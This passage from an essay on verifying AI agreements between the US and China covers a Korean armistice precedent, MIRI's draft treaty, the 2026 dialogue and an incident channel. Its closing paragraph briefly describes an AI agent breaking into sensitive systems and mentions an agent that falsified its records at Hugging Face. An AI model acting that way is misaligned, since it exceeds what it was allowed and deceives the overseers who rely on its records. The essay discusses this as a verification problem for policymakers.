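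The commission had four members and no way to break a tie, so the Poles and Czechoslovaks could block the Swiss and Swedes from investigating an accusation against the North. The teams in the North saw mostly what their hosts chose to show them, while the UN Command accused the North of bringing in combat aircraft by other routes. In the South, American officers suspected the communist inspectors of spying, and crowds demonstrated against them. Within two years, Sweden and Switzerland were asking other governments to shrink or abolish the commission.

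In June 1956 the UN Command expelled the teams from the South, and inspections in the North ended as well. A year later it announced that it no longer considered itself bound by the limit on new weapons, blaming the North's violations. American nuclear weapons arrived in South Korea in early 1958. North Korea forced out the Czech delegation in 1993, after Czechoslovakia had split up, and the Polish one in 1995. Swiss and Swedish officers from the commission remain at the border, decades after its original purpose ended, and now observe military exercises in the South and report on compliance there.

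The tie was an avoidable mistake. In international arbitration, each party commonly names one arbitrator and those two choose a third. An AI commission could do the same, or publish its members' separate opinions when they disagree. Separate opinions are less useful to a leader who must decide quickly, but they prevent one side's nominees from suppressing a finding. A better voting rule would not have opened the North's other ports, though. It also would not stop an American or Chinese nominee from reporting to their own government, and a mixed team lets both governments choose people who will.

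### A technical body that keeps nothing from Washington

Secrecy between members matters much less in the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence. The treaty's technical body would not withhold information from the United States.

One practical argument for such a rule is that the treaty would require the United States to stop building what its leaders regard as the most valuable technology in the world, and they would be reluctant to rely on someone else's verdict. With the underlying data, American analysts could themselves look for cheating. The organization that monitors the nuclear test ban already works somewhat like this. It sends seismic recordings and other measurements to its members and leaves them to judge whether an explosion was a nuclear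 test.

But earthquake recordings reveal little that a country needs to hide, while inspectors at a data center would see a great deal. If the United States had a right to everything they saw and China did not, Beijing would regard the technical body as an arm of American intelligence. If China had the same right, each government would receive the other's secrets, which a neutral certifier was meant to prevent. Equal access would be easier to accept under this treaty than under a looser one, because a country that has really stopped large training runs has fewer new methods to protect, though it would still have chips, buildings and military customers to keep secret.

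### Where the American and Chinese talks stand

The two governments have not yet publicly discussed a certifier. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to start an official AI dialogue. Their last such talks were in May 2024, and later that year they agreed on the importance of human control over nuclear weapons.

The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, led the first round of talks in September, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Bessent wanted the two sides to agree on the main risks, including runaway AI agents and non-state hackers, according to 信報財經新聞's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. At their summit in Washington that week, Trump and Xi endorsed the dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication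 channel* (2026) promised another exchange by November. It used "super intelligence," Trump's preferred term for AI.

Bessent described the American plans in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to discuss how to keep human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would let each government learn how the other tests models, but not test the other's models itself. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that Bessent also mentioned the incident channel but did not say whether it was working.

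Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and said AI must always stay under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The Chinese account reported a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. The new American chip rule took effect the same day, over China's objections.

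Bessent afterward told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. That agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The promise would be very hard to certify, because an inspector would have to establish that an officer had made a real decision and had not simply pressed a button when the system prompted him.

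United Daily News reported that the next round of the dialogue would take place on 27 November, but it is unclear whether it did. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December, according to The Standard's *Pyongyang’s Beijing pivot* (2026).

Even the incident channel raises questions that a certifier would face later. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two countries would then need a common threshold for notifying each other. He thought the channel's survival would depend on how it protected sensitive information. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, also called for rules on which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and on what should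 happen if a government failed to report one. Applying that last rule would require some way to verify that a government had known about an incident and not reported it.

### Too early, or already late

Several specialists think anything more ambitious is out of reach. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. He argued that competition complicates the talks because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing also considers a sweeping framework unrealistic.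 She prefers narrow projects such as technical exchanges on safety tests and joint exercises.

Certifiers would also have little to certify until the two governments agree on a limit, and influential Chinese experts do not want a limit on the pace of development. At the Hong Kong forum, Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, said that development mattered above all and that restrictions should target systems able to exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, compared AI to civil aviation, which has safety standards and compulsory incident reports but no cap on progress. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reported that the experts nonetheless favored working with the United States on safety.

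One argument for starting work on verification now is that most of the technical methods still need years of research. Amodo, the hardware company, argues that the United States and China cannot coordinate the pace of AI development without verification. If leaders suddenly wanted a deal after a disaster, they would have to choose between very intrusive inspections and no verification.

The nuclear test ban offers some support for starting early. In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a group of scientists to work out how countries could pool seismic recordings to detect underground tests. The group ran international trials in 1984 and 1991, before treaty negotiations began, and again in 1995. Governments negotiating the treaty between 1994 and 1996 could therefore build on a monitoring system that experts from rival countries had already tried. The technical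 work did not remove the political obstacles, and the treaty has never entered into force, but the monitoring network operates anyway.

If work starts early, governments might adopt a weak method because it is available, and researchers who test verification equipment together may learn how to defeat it. Still, the two camps disagree less than they seem to, because Chan and McGuire are judging what presidents will sign, and most of the engineering needs neither president's signature. American and Chinese scientists could try to defeat the same device using harmless models, and a third country could draft an immunity agreement before anyone needed it.

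The incident channel might also give a neutral body its first real task. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, asked how either government could assure the other that it was not attacking if an agent from one of its companies broke into sensitive systems. A government could deny an attack by telephone but could not prove the denial that way. A small group of experts acceptable to both sides could examine the agent's instructions and records for an order to attack and report what they found. The group would see only one incident, not a whole program, and the accused government would have a strong reason to let the experts in. The experts would also have to allow for the possibility that the agent had falsified records, as happened at Hugging Face.
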